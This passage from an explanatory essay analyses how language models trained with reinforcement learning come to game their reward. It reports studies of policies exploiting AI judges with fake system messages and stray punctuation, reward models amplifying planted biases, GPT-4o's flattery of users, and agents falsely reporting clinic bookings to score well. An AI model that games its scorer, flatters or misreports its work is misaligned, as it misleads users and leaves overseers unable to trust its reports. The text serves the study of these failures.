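$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies per training step (256), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's replies that follow the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards a pattern earns per step at the start of training.

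Before fine-tuning, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so the team planted them by fine-tuning it on data in which up to 4 percent of the examples followed any one pattern. They rotated the proportions so that a pattern common in one starting policy was rare in another. This let them separate the policy's habits from the judge's errors, but because they planted the patterns, the experiment doesn't show how such habits arise.

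The 36 main runs used seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 of them, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's habits alone identified it in 2. In 5 of the 12, that pattern ranked first on neither factor. Exploitation also began sooner when exposure was higher.

In six further runs, the team planted only two patterns at a time and recorded its predictions beforehand. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. The table shows two of these runs, both with the same judge.

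| Run | Planted pattern | Share of starting replies | Judge wrongly accepts | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Unsupported explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Unsupported explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The judge accepts unsupported explanations equally readily in both runs, but they become dominant only in the run where the policy produces them often enough. How often the policy produces a pattern predicts only which pattern becomes dominant first. In several runs, that pattern was later replaced by another that the judge accepted even more often.

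Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, the ones that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It appeared in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard prompts, and in none of the 12 that used easy prompts. The judges accepted the patterns about equally often in both settings, so the difference must lie elsewhere, and the training algorithm offers a good explanation. It compares each reply with seven others to the same prompt. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the eight, each accepted reply pushes the policy with a strength of

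$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20 percent of replies on hard prompts, which gives a strength of about 1.9, and about 64 percent on easy prompts, which gives 0.7. When honest attempts usually fail, an accepted trick is often the only success in its group.

Swapping the judge while keeping the starting policy comes close to the kind of intervention Sober recommends for separating causes. One judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60 percent of problems, and policies trained against it on hard prompts learned to exploit it in all three runs. The model it was built from accepted the same patterns on 13 and 37 percent of problems, and policies learned to exploit it in only one run of three. The first judge was nonetheless more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9 percent against 93.3. In another four runs, a rule rejected one pattern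 whatever the judge decided. When the rule blocked the pattern that had become dominant before, a different one became dominant.

A hidden checker recorded throughout which answers were correct, but its verdicts had no effect on training. This is good evidence that training selected for acceptance by the judge, and that correct answers became more common only where the judge's acceptance matched correctness. The policy's habits also matter, because training can't favour a behaviour the policy never produces, just as natural selection can't favour a trait that no animal has. These results come from one small model and 14 known patterns, and larger policies may find tricks that nobody has catalogued.

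In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure without planting anything. They trained small models on grade-school mathematics. A judge saw the problem, the true answer, and the model's reply and reasoning, then gave a reward from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the replies filled up with stray brackets and invented formatting.

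A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 37.5 percent of the test problems correctly before training with an AI judge and 1.9 percent afterwards. When a simple rule checked the answers in place of the judge, the same model reached 72.9 percent. The judge was given the correct answers throughout, so access to them doesn't help much if the verdict doesn't have to depend on them.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that such tricks often occur at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change would lose most of the score. They therefore added a penalty for steepness, called gradient regularization, which favors policies whose average score barely changes when their parameters change slightly. With this penalty, accuracy with the judge reached 67.8 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for an ordinary KL penalty. They caution that the method could backfire if a judge gave high scores to a broad, flat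 region of wrong answers.

### Is a judge an audience?

When a policy learns to get wrong answers past a judge, one could say that it has learned to deceive, or that there was nobody to deceive and training found an input for which a function returns a high value.

There is a good case for calling the judge an audience. It responds, at least some of the time, to what a reply means. Several of the 14 patterns resemble familiar ways of conning people, such as claiming authority or impersonating an official. A judge that writes out its reasoning may record how the reply misled it. Most importantly, some of what works on a judge should also work on people.

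*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by AI models on questions that the available evidence can't settle. In one of its medical examples, the supplied excerpts report no trials on preventing an infection and give no probability of prevention, so an honest answer can't give one either. An attacker looked for dishonest answers that the rubric would score above an honest one. The attacker succeeded between 8 and 26 percent of the time, depending on which of eleven models had written the rubrics. A reader who wants a number would probably be pleased with an invented one too, so a policy that learns to invent figures for such a rubric has learned a behavior that also misleads people.

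But many successful tricks have no meaning for a judge to respond to. One of the newer judges in the study by Lyu and colleagues, with 35 billion parameters, accepted a lone punctuation symbol on about 85 percent of problems and a fake system message on fewer than 1 percent. Exact wording also mattered more than it would for a human reader. The acceptance rate for a particular string could differ by as much as 67 percentage points from the average for its pattern. The sharp peaks that Ackermann and colleagues describe would fit these results, since moving a bracket doesn't normally make a persuasive argument unpersuasive.

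The frozen network with a linear classifier on top did a judge's job by supplying the same kind of number, but it is also hard to see as an audience. A frozen judge keeps nothing from one reply to the next, whereas a person who believes a false answer may act on it, repeat it to a friend, or discover the error and become more suspicious.

The judge's lack of memory matters most for the safety concern. Fooling a frozen judge has no lasting effect on it, so a policy can't gradually change the judge the way it might change a person. Fooling the judge can still lead to harm, because the policy can use the same misleading style of argument on its users.

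A developer can check whether the policy has learned such a style by rewording the winning replies and showing them to other judges and to people. A bogus argument should remain fairly persuasive after either change, while a formatting trick will probably stop working after either one. Training against a single judge favors neither kind, as long as the judge accepts both equally often and the policy is equally likely to produce them.

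## What changes with live human raters?

Scoring replies doesn't change a frozen reward model, but reading a reply can change a human rater before they rate it. Someone who reads that their headaches are almost certainly harmless may feel relieved, and still feel relieved when they click thumbs-up.

Live raters make two differences. First, each reply affects the rater before they score it. Second, over many ratings, developers use the new data to refit the reward model, so the policy's replies help shape the function that will score its later ones. Either can happen without the other. A company could pay people to score every reply directly and never fit a reward model, or it could refit one every month on ratings from new contractors who had never used the chatbot.

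### A score from a changed person

In the causal-path test, we consider what happens to the score if we stop the output from having some effect. We can't easily stop a reply from calming someone, but we could show it to a user whose doctor has just told them the headaches are harmless. The reply can't relieve that user much further. If such users rate it lower than worried users do, some of the original rating probably came from relief.

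When a live user rates a reply, the rating depends on a state of mind that can last. Relief, for example, can affect both the user's next rating and whether they see a doctor. A reward model's activations don't persist to the next reply.

Training selects for only some of a reply's effects on the rater. The rating reflects their state when they click, so it doesn't change if the reply keeps them awake worrying a week later. Later effects matter to training only if they affect another score and the algorithm credits that score to the earlier reply.

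### Credit across two rounds

Suppose the same person rates two replies a week apart. If the first reply is plain, the person gives both replies 0.7. If the first is persuasive, the person gives it only 0.6 because it is a little pushy, but it wins their trust and they give the second 0.9.

Judged one rating at a time, the plain reply wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Summed over both rounds, the persuasive one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Many reinforcement learning algorithms count later rewards at a discount, multiplying the second rating by some factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The persuasive reply then wins if

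$$0.6 + 0.9\gamma > 0.7 + 0.7\gamma,$$

which holds whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

The basic RLHF recipe doesn't add up ratings in this way. Each score affects the update only for the reply that received it, so the 0.9 is credited to the second reply. That score doesn't favour any particular kind of second reply, because trust raises the ratings of all the candidates and the algorithm compares each one with the average. This remains true however many times developers collect ratings and refit the reward model, because no round's objective includes the ratings from later rounds.

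Training on whole conversations is different if the objective sums the scores for all the turns or uses one score from the end. Even the first reply then gets credit for later scores, so training can reward an early reply for making the user easier to please. A recommender trained on each user's total clicks over a month has the same property.

Choosing between finished models can also sum ratings across rounds, even if the training objective contains no sum. Suppose a company gives half its users a plain version and half a persuasive version, then keeps whichever gets the higher average rating. The plain version wins if the test lasts for one reply, but the persuasive version wins by 0.75 to 0.70 if it lasts for two.

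### A loop that nobody rewards

Even if training gives a policy no credit for its effects on later rounds, its replies can change raters' preferences, which then change the next policy. Suppose developers run RLHF three times with $\beta = 0.5$, each time starting from a policy that gives a confident reply and a cautious one equally often. At first 60 percent of raters prefer the confident reply, so the best policy gives it 69 percent of the time. People get used to confidence, so suppose the share who prefer it rises by a fifth of the amount by which the policy's rate exceeds 50 percent, to 64 percent. A reward model fitted to their new ratings leads to a policy that is confident 76 percent of the time. After one more round, 69 percent of raters prefer the confident reply and the policy gives it 83 percent of the time.

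Raters might instead grow tired of confident answers. If their preference for them falls by the same rule, the three policies answer confidently 69, 62 and 57 percent of the time.

In both versions, the reward model is frozen while a policy trains against it, and no policy gets credit for changing the raters. But the outcome depends on how people respond while the process is running, so the process as a whole passes the adaptation test for present-day raters, which a single frozen reward model fails. In Sober's terms, each round selects for replies that suit the current raters, and the change in the raters is a by-product. A process that credited policies for later ratings would favor spreading confidence faster where people grow to like it and using it sparingly where they tire of it.

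### Rigging and influencing

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does have such a reason. The agent learns its reward function while maximizing it, over one continuous history of actions and observations, and its final reward is calculated with whatever function it has learned by the end.

In the paper's main example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, which gives 10 points, than as a doctor, which gives 1.

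If the parents agree, asking either one just uncovers a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Formally, the state of the environment $\mu$ fixes the probability of each reward function $R$, and the history $h$ only provides evidence about $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. It can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable, which means that the reward function the agent should expect to end up with,

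$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h],$$

depends on its policy $\pi$. (The full definition applies the same condition from every point partway through the history.)

In an intermediate case, the process is unriggable but influenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has a 50 percent chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the result. But when the parents disagree, its choice still determines which answer counts.

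Riggable learning can lead an agent to sacrifice reward by every standard it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point in either career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get after asking its father, even though asking her is worse by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process produces sacrifices like this under some relabelling of its reward functions, while the best policy for an unriggable process never makes them.

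In a small grid world, they also trained an agent whose parents would both have answered "doctor" if asked. It learned to ask neither. Until it asked, its reward function remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 points under that mixture. Under the correct reward function, it got no reward and a small penalty for moving.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if the other side wins instead. Each colour still has a 50 percent chance of being the one whose win earns the point, so the process counts as unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

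Live raters take the place of the parents. A policy that taught people to like answers that are easy to produce would be rigging its reward. Repeated RLHF makes this possible, because a policy's replies affect which reward function is learned next. But it gives the policy no incentive to do this, since it trains each policy only against a reward function that is already fixed. The danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe arises when developers combine reward learning and policy training and optimize over the whole history.

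They also propose a remedy. In their example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the note itself. An agent told to maximize what someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by writing it. A rough equivalent for chatbots would be to take ratings only from people who had never used the model. Like the path-specific objectives discussed earlier, this remedy removes the agent's influence from the reward. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Developers refit reward models to correct mistakes along the way, so they can't easily have full protection from rigging as well.

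### Replies that bias their own ratings

A policy can also influence its scorer without changing raters' opinions. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that people normally compare replies written by the model being trained, and that a comparison records which reply was better but not why. If the model's good replies share an unrelated quirk, replies with that quirk will win comparisons.

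To demonstrate this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to behave oddly whenever a prompt contained the words "can you". About half of its replies to those prompts were good and mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and the other half were poor and didn't mention it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the replies in place of human raters. Only the preferred reply mentioned "AI" in 41 percent of the resulting training pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12 percent. When people did the ranking instead, the figures were 36 and 1.3 percent.

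When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1, acting as the rater, preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79 percent of the time. But the reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the one with the keyword 77 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning against that reward model, the share of replies containing "AI" rose from 19 to 100 percent. A simpler method, which generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and talk of self-preservation.

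Some of the effect requires no influence on the scorer, although the word "tampering" suggests that the model influenced it. Hahm and colleagues repeated the simpler method with four outside reward models that had never been trained on the policy's replies and that scored replies without the keyword higher when the content was similar. The keyword still became more common, because it came with the better replies. As in the sorting toy, there was selection for quality and selection of the keyword.

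A further experiment isolated the influence that does pass through the reward model. The researchers fitted reward models to the skewed comparisons and used them to train two ordinary models whose replies had no link between keyword and quality. The share of replies with the keyword rose from 10 to 21 percent in one model and from 11 to 15 percent in the other. Training selected for the keyword itself because the reward models had learned to reward it. The effect was much smaller than in the model with the planted habit.

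Refitting the reward model on newer replies took several rounds to help. In each of five rounds, Hahm and colleagues ranked new replies from the best policy so far, added them to the data, fitted a new reward model and trained again from the initial policy. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, when the replies also improved less. By then nearly all the new replies contained the keyword, so comparisons between them gave no evidence in its favour and diluted the older data that did.

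In all of these experiments, the team planted the link between quirk and quality. When they made the two kinds of reply about equally good, the keyword did not spread. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter. But a small share of skewed comparisons may be enough. When 5 percent of the comparisons favoured the keyword and the rest came from a standard dataset, the bias grew about as much as it did with the original data.

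### How much do effects on evaluators matter?

Some people expect live feedback to produce something worse than a stray keyword. *Review of AI Alignment Progress* (2023), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, described language models as "fairly myopic" because their objective is to predict at most a few thousand words. People discussing the post disagreed about whether human feedback makes the models less myopic.

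The argument that optimizing against a learned reward model counts as acting on the world starts with the fact that RLHF scores the whole reply, whereas a model learning to predict text gets feedback on each token. A capable enough policy therefore does best under RLHF by choosing early words for what they make possible later. In the limit, the best policy would work out which sequence of words most strongly affects a human brain, or a model of one, and produce it token by token.

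The reply was that this difference is smaller than it looks, because RLHF can be seen as predicting the next token of a highly rated response. Ordinary prediction also trains on text that people wrote to achieve some result, so both kinds of training can produce a system that picks words for their consequences. On this view, the main danger is a model that has a goal far beyond the current conversation and behaves well only as a means to it, rather than one that plans within a single response. Scoring whole responses doesn't obviously make such a model more likely than prediction does.

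The sceptical side conceded that human feedback brings a new way to fail, in which an output drives its evaluator mad or transforms the world while the evaluation is still going on. But it didn't consider this a particularly important problem for RLHF.

That seems right for a contractor who spends two minutes on a paragraph about headaches. Very little can happen in two minutes, and training could reinforce a reply with such an effect only after coming across one. But the judgement depends on those conditions. An AI agent that works for a month before its manager rates it has time to change the manager's other sources of information, and its score would depend on those changes. With a frozen reward model, more time would make no difference, because there is no evaluator to affect.

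### Rating before the consequences

A live rater can still score a reply before it has had any important effects. Most people who rate the reassuring headache reply do so within a minute, so they base their score on how they expect things to go. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, call this prejudgement. The rater in the earlier example valued the reply at 7 after underestimating a 20 percent risk of missing a serious illness. Even if that rater were live, the true risk would not affect the score.

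One remedy is to have users rate the reply a month later. If every missed illness has come to light by then, four in five users give it 10 and one in five gives it −50. The average is −2, so training now favours the blunt reply, which is worth 6.

But hindsight helps only to the extent that users have found out what happened. If three out of four of the missed illnesses are still unnoticed after a month, only 5 percent of users give the low rating. The average rises back to 7, and the reassuring reply again gets the higher average.

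Delaying the rating also gives the reply more ways to affect its own score. For example, a reply that talks the user out of seeing a doctor can score higher a month later because anyone is less likely to have contradicted it by then, which wouldn't affect an immediate rating. So hindsight makes it harder to score well with advice that soon turns out badly, but it can also reward replies that keep the user from finding out that the advice was bad.

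Developers could avoid the delay by showing raters a simulated account of the following month. The reply would then put no real patient at risk, for example by keeping them from seeing a doctor. But the score would be only as accurate as the simulation, which would be another model's prediction of what happens to people with headaches.

### Raters who see part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and others, mathematically analyzes what happens when raters have incomplete information. It assumes that people judge an AI system's behaviour from partial observations, and that training maximizes how good they believe the behaviour to be. It compares the resulting policy with the policy that best satisfies their actual preferences. Filan discusses this work with Emmons in a podcast interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*.

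The paper identifies two ways a policy can look better than the best policy. Deceptive inflation makes people overestimate the results more than they otherwise would and think better of the policy. Emmons could have done this as a child by sweeping dirt under the couch. Overjustification makes people *underestimate* the results less, but the task suffers. In Emmons's example, a child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the cleaning, which takes longer and interrupts the parents' television.

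Suppose an AI assistant books appointments for a clinic and its raters read only a summary of its work. They overrate the work on some days and underrate it on others, so the average overrating and the average underrating can both be above zero.

| Policy | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Raters' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by true value | 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Leaves failed bookings out of the summary | 7 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
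| Stops often to report its progress | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Training on the raters' estimates selects either of the lower two policies over the best one. The second policy shows deceptive inflation, and the third shows overjustification.

The main theorem is that if training finds the policy that looks best to the raters, and that policy isn't truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because, as the table shows, each estimate equals the true value plus the overestimate minus the underestimate. A policy with a lower true value than the best one can have a higher estimate only if its overestimate is larger or its underestimate is smaller.

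Emmons stresses that the definition of deceptive inflation makes no claim about what the system knows or intends. The term describes behaviour that training selects for, which can arise by trial and error. If opening the fridge somehow convinced people that a robot had cleaned the house, and they gave more thumbs-up as a result, training would find that behaviour even if the robot had no idea what people believe. Recorded ratings can reward behaviour that only looks good, and a reward model fitted to them can carry that error forward. With live raters, training can also try new ways of looking good on people and reinforce the ones that work.

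### Thumbs-up in ChatGPT

A version of this reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

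Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. This can happen even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the click signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering reply gets the higher combined score once the click signal has more than 60 percent of the total weight.

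OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This reverses the numbers in the two-round example. If flattery gets 0.9 today but leaves the user worse off and less satisfied, so that the next reply gets 0.4, the total is 1.3, less than the 1.4 for a plain model that gets 0.7 twice. Summing across rounds would have worked against flattery here, whereas it favoured persuasion before. So whether longer-term feedback makes a model safer depends on whether people come to regret or to like what the model did to them.

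*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that good results from A/B tests, which give different users different versions, persuaded the company to launch it. In those tests, live users' reactions helped decide which version OpenAI released, even if the thumbs data had entered training only through a frozen reward model. After the tests ended, users' complaints also led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

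The case is good evidence that users' approval can make a widely used model more flattering, though it relies on OpenAI's own diagnosis of an update that changed several things at once. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* had already reported manipulative behaviour from this kind of training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, noted that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data, and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI defended the signal, saying it is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who wanted reassurance may also give a thumbs-down to a reply that correctly tells them to see a doctor.

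## What changes when the reward comes from an environment?

A thumbs-down records only that a user disliked a reply. If the reply gave advice about headaches, a developer could instead train on the number of headaches the user had over the following month, which would record part of what the advice did for them.

### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI agents should learn mainly from grounded rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment itself. A health assistant's reward might combine a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might come from exam results. Usually, they write, an expert instead judges whether a health agent's advice or a scientist agent's proposed experiment is good. Because the expert judges these actions "in absence of their consequences", they argue, the ratings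 aren't directly grounded in reality, and an agent trained on them can't discover a strategy that is better than the raters realize.

People can still supply the reward signal. A user might report whether a cake tasted good, how tired they felt after exercise, or how much their head hurt. Silver and Sutton count these reports as grounded because they describe a consequence of the advice. The same user can therefore give an assistant an ungrounded rating when they first read its advice ("that sounds right") and a grounded one after trying it ("it still hurts").

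Some of their other examples fit the definition less well. They list likes as a grounded signal. A like is a real event, but a user can click it a second after reading, before the advice has had any consequences. They also suggest rewarding a science agent with measurements from a materials simulator, such as the tensile strength of a new material. Nobody makes the material, though. The simulator calculates a strength from the proposed design, much as a reward model calculates a score from a reply, and the number would stay the same if real samples cracked. A good simulator is probably far more accurate than a reward model because it uses tested physical laws, but its score still doesn't depend on anything the output caused.

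A grounded reward can also come from a learned network instead of a hand-written formula. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment and returns one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose a developer trains such a network for headache advice and then freezes it. The network has learned to start from 10 and subtract half a point for every day with a headache in the following month, so the reassuring reply scores 8 for a user who has four bad days and 2 for a user who has sixteen. This network is as frozen as the reward model that always gave the reply 2.1, and its scores depend on users only because someone feeds it information about them.

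Silver and Sutton would also adjust the reward network during training based on users' satisfaction. The outer level of this process would optimize for what users say, and the inner level for whichever measurements the network currently rewards. They think this could correct a badly chosen reward in time. For instance, if an agent were making paperclips, its goal could be changed when people showed concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

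An agent rewarded for the absence of complaints can gain by preventing them. The child who chose which parent to ask had the same kind of opportunity, and an agent working for months would have many more. Developers can penalize lying in the same way that they reward correct answers in mathematics, but only when someone notices the lie, so the penalty may favour lies that nobody notices. Repeated corrections might fix every case that developers test and still fail in an extreme or irreversible one.

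### From an answer key to a patient

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use feedback from the world to adapt their behavior. Developers use "environment" almost as broadly. The feedback can come from a stored answer, a temporary folder on a server, a simulated clinic or a real patient, and the two tests give different results for these sources.

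| What the reward is based on | Block an effect of the output | Does the score change? | Change how the world responds and retrain | Does the policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored answer to "Is 91 prime?" | There is no outside effect to block | No | Nothing outside responds | No |
| Tests of a program in a sandbox | Stop the program from running | Yes | Make the computer read dates differently | Yes |
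| Bookings in a simulated clinic | Keep a booking from filling its slot | Yes | Allow double booking | Yes |
| Real patients' headaches | Keep patients from reading the reply | Yes | Have reassured patients skip treatment | Yes |

With an answer key, a short program compares the policy's answer with a stored one and returns 1 or 0, so the score depends only on the text and the key. If the key wrongly lists 91 as prime, training will favour that answer, even though 91 is 7 times 13. If the key came from an experiment, such as a trial of two painkillers, a different result would have produced a different key, just as different raters would have produced a different reward model. In these ways an answer key behaves like a frozen reward model, even though nobody trained it. Whether optimizing against a scorer counts as acting on the world therefore should not depend on whether the scorer was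 learned.

The distinction does matter for accuracy, since an answer key usually has fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model does. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a simple rule of this kind produced much better mathematics than an AI judge.

AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples of learning from experience, also has a scorer that depends only on text. This Google DeepMind system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which checks whether each step follows from the ones before. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what anyone does with it, and checking it changes nothing outside the computer. AlphaProof could go beyond its human examples because the checker correctly judged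 proofs that no person had written. So the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe seems to come from what raters don't know. Scoring text before it has consequences imposes no ceiling in a subject where the text alone determines whether the answer is right.

A sandbox is an isolated part of a computer where a program can run without affecting anything else. When a scorer runs the headache-diary program there, as the code-running judge did, the score depends partly on how the computer behaves. If the sandbox reads 03/04 as 3 April, a program written for American dates will count the wrong days, and retraining on a machine that reads it as 4 March will favour different programs. The policy learns nothing about headaches from this. If the developer resets the sandbox before each run and nothing random happens inside it, nothing carries over from one output to the next, as with the calculator,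 and the developer could in principle store every program's result in a table, as they could with a reward model's scores.

A task with several steps changes this, because the agent's early actions change the situation it acts in later. Suppose an agent books appointments at a simulated clinic with one free slot on Monday and one on Tuesday. The first patient can come on either day, and the second only on Monday. If the agent books the first patient for Monday, the second can't come, and the final score is one booking. If it chooses Tuesday, the final score is two. If the agent initially chooses each day half the time, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ chooses Tuesday 73 percent of the time. If the clinic allowed double booking, both choices would lead to two bookings, and training would leave the agent at 50 percent.

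Training here selects the first booking because of the state in which it leaves the calendar. Scoring each step alone couldn't do that, since the first booking succeeds on either day. Silver and Sutton make the same point about long tasks, where a step may bring no benefit at first, or even do some harm, but still contribute to later success. Training this way could also favour an agent that obtains a password early, because the password makes later steps easier. The calendar is simulated, and the developer may delete it when the task ends, but until then its state persists, which is what matters for the safety concern.

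The reward depends on the task outcome for actual patients only in the last row of the table, and this reward is the most expensive to collect. Suppose one headache reply leads to one fewer bad day a month than another, and the standard deviation between patients is 8 days. A conventional trial would need about 1,000 patients per reply to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A reward model can score both replies in well under a second. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world feedback takes longer, but see an advantage in the delay, since drug trials and other physical experiments may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

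A causal path can also be too weak to train on. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working to reduce global warming could receive a reward based on measured carbon dioxide. One proposal from the agent would hardly change that measurement, while weather, industry and the seasons would change it a great deal. It would therefore be hard to tell during training whether a proposal was good or lucky.

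### A critic that keeps learning

Developers often put a learned model between the environment and the policy, which can make reward from an environment look like reward from a reward model. The actor and critic mentioned earlier are the standard example, and Kenton and colleagues work through a version with a single step. The critic publishes an estimate $Q(a)$ of the reward for each possible action $a$. The actor chooses an action $A$, which affects the state of the world, and the state determines the real reward $R$. The two have different objectives:

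$$\text{actor: maximize } Q(A), \qquad \text{critic: minimize } \big(R - Q(A)\big)^2$$

The actor's objective doesn't include the real reward, so the world influences the actor only through the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' diagram of mechanisms, an arrow therefore runs from the way the state works to the critic's rule, but none runs directly to the actor's rule.

Suppose the actor chooses between the two headache replies, and the critic's estimates are 2.1 for reassurance and 1.1 for bluntness, both correct so far. The actor always picks the reply with the higher estimate. Then something changes, perhaps a new illness that starts with headaches, and reassurance begins to earn 0 every time. After each patient, the critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

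$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,(R - Q_{\text{old}})$$

With $R = 0$, the estimate for reassurance falls to 1.89 after one patient, 1.12 after six and 1.00 after seven. The eighth patient gets the blunt reply. The system has adapted to a change in the world, although the actor followed the same rule throughout.

If the developer had frozen the critic before the illness appeared, its estimates would have stayed at 2.1 and 1.1, and the actor would have given the reassuring reply to both the eighth patient and the eight-thousandth. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this case, but in their diagram, freezing the critic removes the arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic. The actor is then in the same position as a policy trained against a frozen reward model.

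This difference also affects how much detail an analyst can leave out. Kenton and colleagues credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with raising the problem of misleading actor-critic diagrams. They show that a coarser diagram, which leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent that acts to obtain real reward, gets the incentives right. The simplification works because the critic keeps learning from the environment, so the same diagram would be wrong for a system with a frozen critic.

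Common RLHF algorithms train a critic alongside the policy to estimate how well a reply will score. The critic keeps learning throughout the run, but only from the frozen reward model's scores, so it gets better at predicting those scores without learning anything about patients.

Silver and Sutton propose that agents plan with a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action. Their health assistant might predict how a user's heart rate and sleep would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast, and later observations would correct the model's predictions. This agent also uses a learned model to choose its actions. Its choices can adapt to changes in the user's health as long as the corrections continue, but if developers freeze the model, the agent will keep planning for the user as they were at that time.

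### A learned model that reads the transcript

Many agent tasks have no simple test of success. Developers can let the agent act in a sandbox and have a frozen model score the transcript, which records what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. The scorer is a fixed function of text, as in ordinary RLHF, but the agent wrote only some of that text.

When the agent at the simulated clinic requests an appointment, the booking system adds a confirmation or an error to the transcript. If that line affects the score, then so does whatever happened in the booking system. In that case the arrangement passes the causal-path test, even though the scorer is frozen and has no other contact with the clinic. Anything the transcript leaves out has no effect on the score, so a booking that the system confirms but loses an hour later scores as well as one that it keeps.

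The agent can also falsely claim to have made a booking. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time. The scorer gives 1 point when the system confirms a booking and nothing when the agent admits failure, so honest attempts average 0.7. If the scorer gives 0.8 for a confident claim without confirmation, false claims score higher on average and training favours them. If the developer then repairs the booking system so that honest attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, those attempts average 0.9 and retraining favours real bookings.

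With this scorer, training does respond to how the clinic works. Whether it selects for bookings or for claims about bookings depends on how often bookings succeed compared with how generously the scorer treats unsupported claims. Agents trained this way may therefore be most likely to learn false reporting on the hardest tasks, where honest work gets the least reward.

A developer can measure the scorer's weakness by taking a finished transcript and replacing the system's "booking confirmed" with an error message, while leaving the agent's words unchanged. If the score hardly moves, the scorer has been rewarding the agent's description of events. Keeping the confirmation and making the agent's report less confident shows how much the description adds to the score. Checking the booking database would be better than either edit, because the database doesn't contain the agent's account. But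 this is possible only for tasks where a database or something similar records what the developer cares about.

### When the agent can reach its scorer

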